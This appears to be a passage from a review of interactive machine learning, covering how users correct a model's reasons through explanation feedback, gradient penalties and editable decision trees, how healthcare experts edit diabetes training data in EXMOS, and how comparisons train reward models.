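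The language model can always produce a plausible reason for the user's action, even when the user had a different reason or none. Once the system applies that reason to the whole collection, it produces tidy groups that seem to confirm the reason even if it is wrong. A silhouette score calculated from the system's own labels would also be high. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may misread the analyst's intent, but argue that writing the interpretation down at least makes the error visible.

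That works only if users read the description and are willing to disagree with it. An example from a furniture-arranging task suggests that some will simply accept what the model proposes. In *Co-DSL* (2026), a language model added an equal-spacing rule that a participant had not asked for, and the participant called it a "good idea" and kept it. The rule may well have improved the room. But a biologist sorting cells by an abnormality that has no name yet could lose the new observation by accepting a familiar category the software offers.

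Even when the name is correct, the language model can mislabel individual images, so a user should also check a sample of the labels. For images near the boundary between two categories, the rules on a cluster card would help more than a one-word name.

The test results above for DeepSI, ImageSI, NeuralSI, CriterionSI and the two text-steering methods all come from simulated users, and the worked examples come from researchers who knew what they wanted the map to show. Real users may not arrange items so purposefully. In *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis*, Eschner, Kramml and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people 100 images of workers in different occupations on a large touch table, and a laptop to write down the concepts they noticed. Participants rarely arranged the images into meaningful groups. They mostly described the images in words, using several kinds of property at once, which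 a single position on a map can't easily express.

No model was learning from the table, so participants had less reason to arrange the images carefully than a user of CriterionSI would. Even so, the study suggests that users may not have a reason for every position. Eschner and colleagues also found that CLIP, the network that compares pictures with text, did not reliably identify which images fitted the participants' concepts. CriterionSI also depends on this step, but uses a different kind of model for it.

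When the items are texts, people also have to read each one before they know where to drag it. *KeySI* (Zhu, Chen and Faust, 2026) lets users group keywords instead. The software finds documents that contain the keywords, discards those whose embeddings don't fit the group (such as a crime report about a baseball bat in a group about sport), and fine-tunes the embedding model on the rest. Zhu and colleagues report that, in a user study, grouping keywords took less manual work than dragging documents in DeepSI. A keyword also states the user's meaning more directly than a position does, which leaves less to infer. Keywords are therefore the better starting point for users who can already name the topic, while dragging suits those who recognise a similarity before they can describe it.

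## Correcting the reasons a model gives

A model can give the right answer for a reason that will fail on new cases. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model meant to help hospitals prioritise patients with pneumonia. The model learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk, although pneumonia is more dangerous for people with asthma. Better care had improved the outcomes of the asthma patients in the hospital records. Relabelling couldn't have fixed the model, because the recorded outcomes were accurate.

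Confirming a model's correct answers doesn't do much to correct its reasons, because training on a label hardly changes a model that already gives that label a high probability, even if the model relied on the wrong evidence. Users need a way to mark the reason as wrong while accepting the answer.

An explanation, such as highlighted words or image regions, gives the user something to correct. In the system Teso and Kersting (2018) built in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, the user supplies the right label if the answer is wrong. If the answer is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the parts of the explanation that should not matter. If both are right, the user does nothing.

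### A lesion and a watermark

Suppose a model detects skin disease in photographs using two features. x₁ is 1 if the photograph shows a lesion (an area of abnormal skin), x₂ is 1 if it has a clinic's watermark, and each is 0 otherwise. In the training data, every diseased patient came from a clinic that watermarks its photographs and every healthy person came from one that doesn't, so the two features always agree. The model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which should be 1 for disease and 0 for health.

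For a healthy person both features are 0, so the output is 0 whatever the weights are. For a diseased patient the output is w₁ + w₂, so training minimises

$$(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$$

Any two weights that add up to 1 bring this error down to zero. They give very different results once the features stop agreeing:

| w₁ (lesion) | w₂ (watermark) | Output with both | Lesion, no watermark | Watermark, no lesion |
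|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The model in the last row would miss every case of disease at a clinic that doesn't stamp its photographs. All three models score perfectly on test photographs from the original two clinics, so testing on those would not reveal the problem. More labels from those clinics would not help, because each one repeats a term that is already zero. If both weights start at 0, ordinary training raises them equally and stops when each reaches 0.5.

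### Changing word weights in EluciDebug

When each feature has a name, the user can change its weight directly. Here, the user could delete the watermark feature, and retraining would give the lesion a weight of 1.

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, applied this idea to text. Their tool, EluciDebug, sorts messages into two folders, such as hockey and baseball, and shows which words led to each decision. Users can add words, remove them, or drag a bar to change how strongly a word counts towards a folder. The classifier underneath, called naive Bayes, estimates how likely each word is to appear in each folder:

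$$\Pr(\text{word} \mid \text{folder}) = \frac{p + F}{\sum p + \sum F}$$

F is the number of times the word appears in the folder's training messages. p is the number of imaginary appearances added to that count, normally one, so that a word missing from the folder doesn't get a probability of zero. The sums run over all the words the classifier uses. Dragging a bar up increases p.

Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which appear 90 times in total in each folder. "Goalie" appears four times in the hockey messages and never in the baseball ones. With p set to 1 for every word, the probability of "goalie" is (1 + 4)/(10 + 90) = 0.05 for hockey and 1/100 = 0.01 for baseball, so each "goalie" in a new message multiplies the odds of hockey over baseball by five. If the user drags the hockey bar for "goalie" until p is 11, its hockey probability becomes 15/110, or about 0.14, and the factor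 rises to nearly 14. Every other word now counts slightly less towards hockey, because the denominator has grown from 100 to 110. EluciDebug also increases p as the user labels more messages, so that new labels don't dilute the correction.

Kulesza and colleagues tested the tool with 77 people, none of whom had programming experience beyond an introductory course. Thirty-seven could only label messages, while the other 40 also had the explanations and word controls. Everyone started with five labelled messages in each folder and 1,185 unlabelled ones, and had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a folder contains most of the messages that belong there and few that don't.

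| Average result | Labels only | Labels and word controls |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| F1 with a short list of words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

For the labels-only group, the software kept the ten most informative words. Participants in the other group started with ten words, then added 34.5 and removed 8.2 on average, finishing with about 36. This difference makes the comparison somewhat uneven. However, letting the software choose up to 50 words had not improved its score in an earlier test, so the choice of words probably mattered more than their number.

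After the sessions, the researchers retrained the classifiers using every word in the labelled messages, and the labels-only group's classifiers scored higher. Each action by the other group had improved the model more, but both groups had half an hour, and people can label a message about sport quickly. Kulesza and colleagues do not say which messages they used to calculate F1. If they included messages that participants had labelled, the scores would partly measure performance on training data and would favour the group that labelled more.

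Word controls therefore look most useful when labelled examples are scarce, such as when a user has just created a folder. When there are plenty of messages and they are quick to label, a non-expert's time is probably better spent labelling. The word controls also suited the task because anyone who knows hockey can name some relevant words. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) points out that it is much harder to rank the columns in a table of job candidates by importance.

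### Adding counterexamples

A user cannot delete a "watermark" feature from a real photograph, because the input is thousands of pixels that a neural network combines in ways nobody has named. Teso and Kersting's system, CAIPI, changes the training data instead.

CAIPI chooses an item, predicts its label and explains the prediction with a program called LIME. LIME changes parts of the item, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula that gives each part a weight. The user sees the parts with the largest weights and marks any that should be irrelevant. For each marked part, the software makes several copies of the item, replacing that part with random content or content from another item. It adds these copies to the training data with the original label and retrains the model.

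In the watermark example, the user marks the watermark on a photograph of a diseased patient. The software makes a copy without the watermark and labels it as diseased. The model's output for this copy is w₁ alone, so the total error becomes

$$(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2 + (w_1 - 1)^2$$

Only w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 make both terms zero.

This approach works with any model that the user's software can retrain, but someone has to decide how to replace the marked part. If the software covers every watermark with a grey rectangle, for example, the model might learn to use the rectangle instead. And if the user marked the lesion by mistake, the software would produce photographs of healthy-looking skin labelled as diseased.

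Teso and Kersting tested the method on a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten categories. They added a grey patch to a corner of every picture. The shade of the patch indicated the category in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. The network classified 48% of the test pictures correctly without corrections and 82% with one counterexample for every training picture.

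The improvement is large, and the test pictures were new to the model. But a program supplied the marks, and it marked every patch correctly. The 17 students in the user study answered questions about trust and did not correct anything. Teso and Kersting note that non-experts' corrections may be incomplete or wrong, and suggest giving the counterexamples less weight in training.

Another of their experiments shows that the model has to be able to follow the correction. Each picture was a grid of 25 coloured squares, and two rules about the colours fitted all the labels equally well. The researchers chose one rule and marked squares that only the other rule used. The counterexamples had little effect on a kind of classifier that tends to spread its weight across many features, but they steered the model towards the chosen rule when the classifier was a kind that favours using few features.

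### Penalising reliance on marked regions

Ross and colleagues leave the training data alone and change the total that training minimises. Their rule uses the input gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if one input, such as the brightness of a pixel, changed by a tiny amount. A large gradient means the output is sensitive to that input. The full formula is

$$L = -\sum_{n} \log p_n + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\, g_{nd}^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_{j} \theta_j^2, \qquad g_{nd} = \sum_{k} \frac{\partial \log q_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}$$

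q is the probability that the model gives to class k for item n, and p is the probability it gives to the item's correct class. The first part of L is the usual loss, which is small when p is high. In the second part, A is 1 where the user has marked input d of item n as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, so only marked inputs add to the total. The input gradient g is the gradient of the sum of the log probabilities over all classes. If the output is sensitive to a marked input, the square of g is large, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. The third part is a common penalty on large weights throughout the network. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third parts count.

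In the two-feature model, raising x₂ slightly changes the output by w₂ times as much, so the gradient for the watermark is w₂. Leaving out the logarithms and the third part, marking the watermark gives

$$(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2 + \lambda w_2^2$$

Setting both slopes to zero, as with the three wines, gives two conditions:

$$w_1 + w_2 - 1 = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (w_1 + w_2 - 1) + \lambda w_2 = 0$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves λw₂ = 0. For any λ above zero, w₂ must be 0 and w₁ must be 1, which is the first row of the table. The model now gives the right answer whether or not the photograph has a watermark.

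The penalty is closely related to a counterexample. If the software stamped the watermark on a photograph of a healthy person and kept the label "healthy", the model would output w₂ and the error would be w₂², the same term as in the penalty. The two methods can differ in a neural network because the gradient describes only tiny changes, and adding or removing a watermark is a large change. The penalty doesn't require anyone to decide what should replace the marked region, but the software needs access to the model's internals to calculate gradients.

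Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. As in the clothing pictures, the shade indicated the correct answer in the training data but was random in the test data. The network scored 99.6% on the training data and 55% on the test data when the researchers didn't mark the patches. When they did, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on digits without patches.

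The researchers knew where the patches were and marked every one, but a domain expert could hardly do that for thousands of photographs. In their test with coloured squares, marking about 1,000 pictures, or 5% of the data, changed which rule the model learned. When they included some marked pictures in every small training batch, 50 were enough, and an expert could mark 50 photographs in an afternoon.

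To choose λ₁, Ross and colleagues recommend increasing it until the first two parts of the formula are about the same size. If λ₁ is much too high, the model performs no better than guessing. The usual method of trying several values and keeping the one that scores best on a development set is unreliable here, because a development set from the same clinics would contain the same watermarks, and a model that relied on them would score well.

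The user also has to see a wrong reason before marking it, and the explanation may not show it. Ross and colleagues combined measurements of flowers with unrelated measurements of tumours and trained a network on both. Accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data, so the network relied on them. But LIME listed only one important feature, which came from the tumour data, so a user who saw that explanation would have had no reason to object. The input gradients did reveal the flower measurements, and penalising the network for using them made accuracy almost the same with and without them.

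For users who can't say in advance which features are misleading, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of models. The software penalises each new model for relying on the inputs that mattered most to the earlier ones, so the models reach their answers in different ways. A domain expert then picks the model whose reasons make the most sense. On the digits with grey patches, the second model already ignored the patches enough to recover normal accuracy. Choosing between a few models may be easier for a non-expert than marking regions, though the researchers didn't test this with users.

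### Do the marks matter?

A penalty based on a user's marks might improve a model simply by acting as regularisation, the general name for changes to training that reduce overfitting. An improvement after explanation feedback therefore doesn't prove that the model learned from the content of the marks.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, found evidence of this in models that answer questions about pictures. Such models often guess from the question alone. If most training questions about the colour of bananas have the answer "yellow", a model can do well without using the picture. The researchers used a dataset whose common answers differ between the training and test questions, so such guessing fails.

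Two existing methods, HINT and SCR, were supposed to solve the problem by training models to rely on the image regions that people considered relevant. Shrestha and colleagues ran both again with the wrong regions:

| Regions used in training | Test accuracy, HINT | Test accuracy, SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant, according to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
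| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |

The differences in accuracy between training on relevant, irrelevant and random regions were not statistically significant. A simple penalty that pushed the model's score for every answer towards zero, without using any regions, reached 48.9% accuracy. All these methods lowered accuracy on the training questions. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods worked by reducing the model's reliance on the common answers. On a second dataset, where the common answers were the same in training and testing, training on the relevant regions reduced accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

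This is a serious problem for HINT and SCR, but it applies only partly to the correction methods above. The shortcut in these models came from the wording of the questions, so no mark on a picture could identify it, whereas a user who marks a watermark identifies the shortcut itself. General regularisation would not help in the watermark example, because a penalty on the squares of both weights treats the lesion and the watermark alike. It would shrink both weights slightly and keep them equal. The result also depends on what the user marks. Marking the lesion by mistake would give w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, the worst row of the table.

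Ross and colleagues' experiment with coloured squares supports this reply. One of the two rules concerned the corner squares. When the researchers marked everything except the corners as irrelevant, the model reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training pictures, but it needed almost 10,000 when they marked nothing. When they marked the corners as irrelevant, accuracy fell unless there was plenty of training data. If any penalty worked equally well, the choice of squares would not have mattered so much.

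Even in the question-answering study, models trained with human marks based more of their correct answers on relevant regions than models trained with wrong or random regions did. The share was still low, about 30% for HINT and 20% for SCR.

In the grey-patch experiments, both research teams compared correct marks with no marks, but not with random marks. Developers who test a correction tool should include random marks as a control, since they take little effort to add. Shrestha and colleagues also recommend reporting training accuracy alongside test accuracy, because a model that has learned better reasons should not get much worse on its training data.

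### What people say about explanations

In the experiments with patches and coloured squares, researchers or programs made the marks. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviewed 15 studies that used feedback on explanations to repair language-processing models. Ten involved real people, four used simulated feedback, and one did not report where the feedback came from. Most dealt with sorting texts into categories, and only two used the pretrained language models that were already standard in the field.

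In a 2016 study by Ribeiro and colleagues, crowd workers looked at LIME explanations for ten texts at a time and identified words that should not have mattered. The researchers removed those words from the training data and retrained the model. They repeated this for three rounds, and the model worked better on new kinds of text after each round. This is direct evidence that people with no special training can correct a model's reasons. But the texts came from old online discussion groups, where misleading clues such as punctuation habits are common and easy to recognise, so the result may not extend to subtler problems. *XAL* also cites a warning that people who adjust a few features at a time often produce an overfitted model.

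*XAL* describes an experiment on whether explanations help people label data. The analysis covers 36 crowd workers, who judged whether people in census data earned more than $80,000 a year. One group of 12 saw only the person's details, another also saw the model's prediction, and the third saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five features that had influenced it most. Each participant labelled 20 cases for a model at an early stage of training and 20 for one near the end. The software retrained the model after every label and tested it on a held-out quarter of the data.

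At the early stage, model accuracy rose by 13.7 percentage points with no prediction shown, 11.7 with predictions and 11.8 with explanations. At the late stage, it barely changed in any group. The differences between groups were not significant, so there is no sign that explanations led to better models. Explanations helped participants who had done well in the practice task to label more accurately, but made those who had done badly more likely to accept the model's wrong answers.

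The model learned only from the labels, so the experiment didn't test feedback on explanations as a way to correct it. But participants who saw the charts could comment on them, and their comments show what corrections people want to make. Of 142 usable comments, 81 asked for a feature to count for more or less, as in "marital status should be weighted somewhat less". Another 28 asked for the model to drop or add a feature, or to reverse a feature's effect. CAIPI and the penalty from Ross and colleagues only let a user mark something as irrelevant, so they could not carry out most of these requests. EluciDebug's bars come closer to supporting them. Participants also tended to comment on one feature at a time, so software shouldn't assume that people approve of the features they don't mention.

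Participants also rated each explanation, and when they agreed with the model's prediction, they gave similar ratings whether the prediction was right or wrong. This is discouraging for methods like CAIPI, which rely on users questioning the reasons for answers they accept. A tool might work better if it asked users which features should matter before showing them the model's answer.

### Rewriting the model's rules

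A user could edit the rules that govern all the model's predictions, instead of marking one explanation at a time. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes CoExplain, a tool that displays a small neural network as a decision tree, a flow chart of questions such as "Is the house older than 50 years?" The user can add, remove or change questions. CoExplain then converts the edited tree back into an equivalent network, in which each question becomes a pair of artificial neurons, one for "yes" and one for "no".

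The network can then continue training, and the software turns the result into a suggested new tree. The user can restrict the training to the thresholds, such as the 50 years, or let it rearrange the whole tree. Two sliders control how closely the suggestion must match the user's tree in structure and predictions. This help addresses a difficulty seen in a preliminary study with 14 people, who often struggled to choose thresholds. Most also preferred rules that made sense to them over rules that scored higher. One said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic."

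In the main study, 43 participants from a university worked with models that predicted income, house prices and heart disease. Most had no specialist knowledge of these tasks. For each task, the researchers divided the data into two populations with different patterns. They trained the model on one, then gave participants a set of rules derived from the other, the target population. One group could only read the model's tree, another could edit it by hand, and a third used CoExplain. The researchers then measured accuracy on test data from both populations.

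| Average result | Read only | Edit by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the target population | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Accuracy on the original population | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Editing time | – | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

Editing adapted the model to the target population but made it less accurate on the original one, and CoExplain reduced that loss. The gains on the target population look large, but the overall difference between the three groups was not statistically significant, and the effect varied a lot from task to task. Losing accuracy on the original population may not matter for a clinic whose patients differ from those in the training data, but it would matter for a model that has to serve both populations.

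Participants also started with rules that the researchers had derived from the target population. The study therefore shows that people can transfer good rules into a model, but it provides less evidence about whether their own knowledge would have improved it. In a simulation of the heart disease task, Chen and colleagues found that the model needed 148 labels to match CoExplain. They estimate that a person would take about 16 minutes to provide that many. But CoExplain users had the advantage of seeing the rules, while the simulated labeller gave the model only individual answers.

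Decision trees suit tables with a few named columns, but an expert's reasons for classifying a cell under a microscope are harder to put into that form. *Explanation-Driven Interventions for Artificial Intelligence Model Customization* (Esposito, Calvano and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for specialists who diagnose allergies and inflammation from samples of nasal cells. The system, Rhino-Cyt, sorts the cells into nine types and gives a written justification for each decision. The specialist can change the cell type, rewrite the justification, or both.

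This design does not yet specify how a rewritten sentence should change the classifier. Esposito and colleagues say that with a simple model such as a decision tree, the software could apply the edit directly. With a neural network, it would turn the edit into extra training data, and they list several possible techniques without choosing one. Converting "the nucleus has two lobes" into useful training images is much harder than erasing a watermark. If a separate language model writes the justifications, an edit might improve the wording without correcting the classifier's mistakes.

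Esposito and colleagues published the design without a user evaluation, which they planned as future work. To find out whether the edits had corrected the classifier, that evaluation would have to measure how well the classifier identifies cells in new samples, not just whether its justifications improved.

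## Letting domain experts edit the training data

In data-centric steering, the expert edits the training data directly and the software retrains the model on the result. For example, a nurse might remove blood pressure readings of zero, which are impossible in a living patient. When an allergy specialist rewrites an explanation instead, the software has to work out how the training data should change.

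Such a zero usually means that nobody recorded a measurement, and domain experts can act on it in several ways. In medical data, features are usually called variables.

| Edit | What changes in the training data | Cost when the problem is a zero for blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude a variable | Every patient loses that variable | The model can't use the correct readings either |
| Set plausible limits | Patients outside the limits disappear | Their age, glucose level and diagnosis disappear too |
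| Remove a suspect record | One patient disappears | The same, and the expert has to find each record |
| Approve an automatic repair | Software deletes, alters or adds records | The expert has less control over the changes |

### The diabetes system and its dashboard

*EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets healthcare workers edit the training data for a model that predicts diabetes. The data cover 768 Pima Indian women over 21, with eight variables that include glucose level, blood pressure, body mass index and age. The researchers chose this dataset because it is flawed, with many zeros and extreme values and far more women without diabetes than with it. The model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

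The full dashboard shows the model's accuracy, how much it has changed since the previous version, and the number of patients and variables. Three panels describe the data: a list of findings such as the percentage of extreme values, a chart of each variable's distribution, and a data quality score. Two more describe the model. One lists if-then rules that approximate its decisions, and the other ranks the variables by their influence on its predictions.

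On the manual editing screen, users switch variables on or off and move sliders to set upper and lower limits. The automatic screen lists problems such as outliers, explains how each could affect the model, and shows the data before and after a repair. Users choose which problems the software should fix.

### From a zero to a new model

Suppose a nurse opens the blood pressure chart and sees a group of patients at zero. The nurse raises the lower limit to 40, and the chart changes to show the remaining patients. After the nurse saves the change, the software trains a new model without the excluded patients and recalculates its accuracy and explanations.

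The zeros matter because a decision tree divides patients at thresholds. Suppose one tree asks whether blood pressure is below 60. Ten patients have real readings between 40 and 60, and one of them has diabetes. Another ten have a zero, and five of those have diabetes. Before the edit, the tree estimates the risk for everyone below 60 as

$$\frac{1+5}{10+10} = 0.30$$

After the edit, the estimate is 1/10. A new patient with a real reading of 55 gets an estimate based on similar patients instead of on missing measurements.

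The same edit can harm other patients. If the clinic keeps entering zero when nobody has measured a patient's blood pressure, the new tree will give those patients a 10% risk too, although half of the earlier patients with a zero had diabetes. The clinic therefore also has to change how it handles missing readings in new records.

Automatic repairs can also interact badly with the zeros. The method SMOTE makes up for a shortage of patients with diabetes by creating synthetic ones, each with values between those of two similar real patients. If one has a blood pressure of 0 and the other of 70, the synthetic patient could have 35. *Explanatory Debiasing* (Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues, 2025) describes another implausible synthetic patient, with a high obesity level but a body mass index below 18, which means underweight. A nurse would spot either record, but only if the software displayed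 it.

### What the explanations added in EXMOS

The main EXMOS experiment compared three versions of the dashboard. One had only the panels about the data, another had only those about the model, and the third had both. All participants could edit the training data by hand or approve automatic repairs. They had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy as much as they could.

The researchers recruited 92 people through the health science faculty at the University of Maribor and analysed the results of the 70 who finished all the tasks and questions. They included nurses, paramedics, healthcare assistants and trainees, and all had experience of caring for people with diabetes. Of the 70, 63 were under 30.

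| Result | Data panels | Model panels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who raised accuracy above the starting level | 59% | 40% | 89% |
| Share of manual edits that did so | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Share of automatic repairs that did so | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.59 |

Final accuracy was significantly higher with both sets of panels than with either alone. The difference between the data panels and the model panels was not significant, so it matters less that the percentages for those two groups don't match their reported sizes of 25 and 27. The percentages would fit if the sizes were swapped.

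Only 18 people remained in the group with both sets of panels. If the 92 recruits were split about equally among the groups, roughly 13 of the 22 people excluded came from this one. Its members also reported a heavier workload, so the people who struggled most with the fuller dashboard may have given up and dropped out of the results. That would inflate the 89%. Bhattacharya and colleagues do not report how many people each group lost.

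The versions made no significant difference to how well participants understood the system, how well they thought they understood it, or how much they trusted it. The researchers infer that the extra panels did not harm understanding or trust, but a study with groups this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

Interviews with another 30 healthcare workers suggest why the data panels might help. Fourteen said the panels helped them understand what had changed after an edit, and 16 said explanations of the model were not enough on their own. One participant could see that accuracy had risen but not why. Participants also judged variables by their own experience instead of the model's ranking. One said that some specialist doctors might consider insulin important but that nurses did not, so which variables are kept may depend on who edits the data.

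### Editing by hand and approving repairs

In EXMOS, manual edits succeeded more often than automatic repairs with every version of the dashboard. But participants chose which method to use and could combine them, so the comparison wasn't controlled. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) compared the two methods directly by randomly assigning people to one or the other.

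The study involved 74 doctors, nurses and paramedics, some still in training, who were recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. All had experience with diabetic patients. They were split into two groups of 37, and everyone saw the full dashboard and had ten minutes to edit the data and retrain the model. The patient data were the same as in EXMOS, but the model used LightGBM, a method that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

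| Result | Manual edits | Automatic repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who raised accuracy above the default | 84% | 67% |
| Average share of a participant's configurations that improved accuracy | 0.71 | 0.51 |

A configuration is a set of edits that a participant used to retrain the model. The percentages correspond to about 31 and 25 people, and a gap of six could arise by chance. Stronger evidence comes from the researchers' comparison of all participants' final accuracy, which was significantly higher with manual editing. Their test statistic implies that a randomly chosen person from the manual group would achieve higher final accuracy than one from the automatic group about 77% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. The manual group clicked more, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they retrained the model.

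The paper plots the final scores but doesn't state the average accuracy gain for either group, and even a tiny gain counts as a success in the table. For example, if the researchers measured accuracy on a fifth of the 768 patients, one extra correct prediction would raise it by about 0.65 percentage points and put a participant above the default.

Trust rose slightly in both groups, but neither the rises nor the difference between them was significant. People who reached higher accuracy did not trust the system significantly more. Participants' scores on a test about how the system worked rose significantly in the manual group but not in the automatic group. However, the two groups' improvements did not differ significantly, so this doesn't establish that manual editing teaches people more.

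Participants' comments were more mixed than the trust scores. Some said that experimenting with the settings helped them understand the predictions. Others worried about damaging the data, and one wrote that "incorrect changes can be too risky". Some people in the manual group became sceptical when their edits lowered the accuracy.

### Which patients the accuracy score covered

The EXMOS paper states that its dashboard showed the model's accuracy on test data, starting at 80%. Participants could retrain the model repeatedly, and the researchers told them to finish with the highest-scoring configuration. Because the displayed score guided the edits, it can't also serve as an independent test of them.

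The 2025 paper does not specify whether its accuracy scores come from training data or test data. Participants could change the data several times to maximise accuracy, and those who were discouraged by a falling score had evidently seen the result of one attempt before making another.

Neither paper says whether a user's limits also removed patients from the data used to measure accuracy. This could change the meaning of the results. Suppose a model is right about 120 of 150 test patients, or 80%. Ten of the 150 have a zero for blood pressure, and the model is right about only four of them. If the new limit removes those ten from the test data too, the score becomes

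$$\frac{120-4}{150-10} = \frac{116}{140} \approx 0.83$$

Accuracy appears to rise by three percentage points even if the model's predictions don't change. But if the limit applies only to the training data, a sensible edit may lower the score because the test data still contain the zeros that the new model was not trained on.

These doubts also affect the comparison between the two methods. Both groups retrained about equally often, so extra attempts probably don't explain manual editing's advantage. But the sliders offer far more combinations than a short list of repairs, so people had more chances to find one that happened to suit the patients being scored. If the limits set with the sliders also changed which patients were scored, the manual group could directly remove difficult cases from the score.

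The 2025 study supports only the conclusion that healthcare workers raised the system's accuracy score more successfully by editing the data themselves than by approving repairs. It doesn't establish that their edits made the model better at predicting diabetes in new patients. Bhattacharya and colleagues warn that giving experts direct control could lead to overfitting without rigorous checks by AI specialists. They have published the system's source code, so another team could check how it calculates accuracy and repeat the measurement on patients whose data nobody has edited.

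Repeating the studies with different data would also help. *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2024) reports a total of 174 healthcare experts across the three studies of the system, but they all worked with the same records of 768 women.

### Who disappears from the data

A blood pressure of zero is an error, but other unusual values can come from real patients. To illustrate the sliders, the EXMOS paper describes an expert who excludes everyone over 80. The model would still make a prediction for an 85-year-old, but it would base it only on data from people aged 80 or younger.

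Experts sometimes have good reasons to narrow the data. One nurse in the interviews liked manual editing because it could make results more reliable for a specific group of patients. That is reasonable if the clinic uses the model only for that group. The software could store the limits with the model and warn users when a new patient falls outside them.

Removing records with missing values can also exclude people the expert didn't mean to remove. Suppose a dataset has 720 patients from a city hospital and 80 from a rural clinic whose blood pressure monitor often breaks. Eight hospital patients and 40 clinic patients have no blood pressure reading. If the expert sets a lower limit on blood pressure, the 48 people without a reading are removed. They are only 6% of the total but include half the clinic's patients, so the clinic's share of the data falls from 10% to about 5%.

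*Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) warns that discarding or altering records with missing values can have an important effect on fairness. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues found that automated cleaning can make a model's predictions less fair. They also examined whether the records that common error-detection methods flag are linked to people's sex, race and age.

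The dashboard's data quality score could encourage experts to remove too much. Outliers lower the score, so deleting unusual patients' records will tend to raise it, whether their values are wrong or merely rare. Participants in both studies connected data quality with trust. After deleting extreme values, one EXMOS interviewee said, "I trust the system better now as there are no extreme values".

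The EXMOS paper recommends a warning when an edit removes a large share of the patients, but losing 6% of them, as in the rural clinic example, might not trigger one. A count of the patients removed from each age group, sex and clinic would reveal the loss. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Learned from EXMOS User Studies*, also recommend keeping a history of edits so that users can undo them, and having colleagues approve changes. A colleague from the rural clinic might notice a problem that a city nurse had missed.

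Another option is to add patients to groups that have too few. *Explanatory Debiasing* measures a group's representation rate, which is its size divided by the size of the largest group. If the largest group is 500 patients with a mild condition, a group of 150 with a moderate condition has a rate of 150/500, or 0.3. In the study's system, experts choose which groups need more records and set plausible ranges for the values in those records. The software then generates synthetic patients, and the experts correct or discard the implausible ones.

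In a study with 35 healthcare experts, Bhattacharya and colleagues found that this approach reduced the imbalance between groups without making the model less accurate. But a representation rate counts records, so it rises with every synthetic patient, realistic or not. The software builds those patients from the few real ones it has, so a working blood pressure monitor would help the rural clinic more than 40 synthetic patients would. The researchers recommend warning experts who request many more synthetic patients than the real data can support.

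## Comparing outputs, setting priorities and adjusting controls

A nurse who deletes a blood pressure of zero knows what is wrong with the record, but other users can only judge a result, not supply a better one. Someone who wants a simulated robot to do a backflip can't specify the force each joint should apply at each moment, but can watch two attempts and say which looks more like a backflip. Software can learn from that choice. It can also let the user state which errors matter most, or offer controls that the user adjusts until the output looks right.

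### How comparisons train a reward model

Such a robot learns by reinforcement learning. A program tries actions, receives a number called a reward for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Normally someone has to write a formula for the reward, which is hard for a goal like a backflip. Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces the formula with a reward model, a neural network that uses people's choices between outputs to learn how to score them. Developers also use this method to train chatbots.

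The usual way to learn from these choices is the Bradley-Terry model. It converts the scores of two outputs, A and B, into the probability that a person will prefer A:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here r is the score that the reward model gives an output. If it scores one clip of the robot at 2 and another at 1, the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, that the user will prefer the first clip. If the user does prefer it, training raises the first score and lowers the second with a strength of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the user prefers the second clip, training does the reverse with a strength of 0.73. As with yes-or-no labels, an unexpected answer changes the model more, even if the user gave it carelessly.

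Each choice also changes the scores of clips that nobody has compared. The robot's control program then trains to get high scores from the reward model, so the correction can affect everything the robot does.

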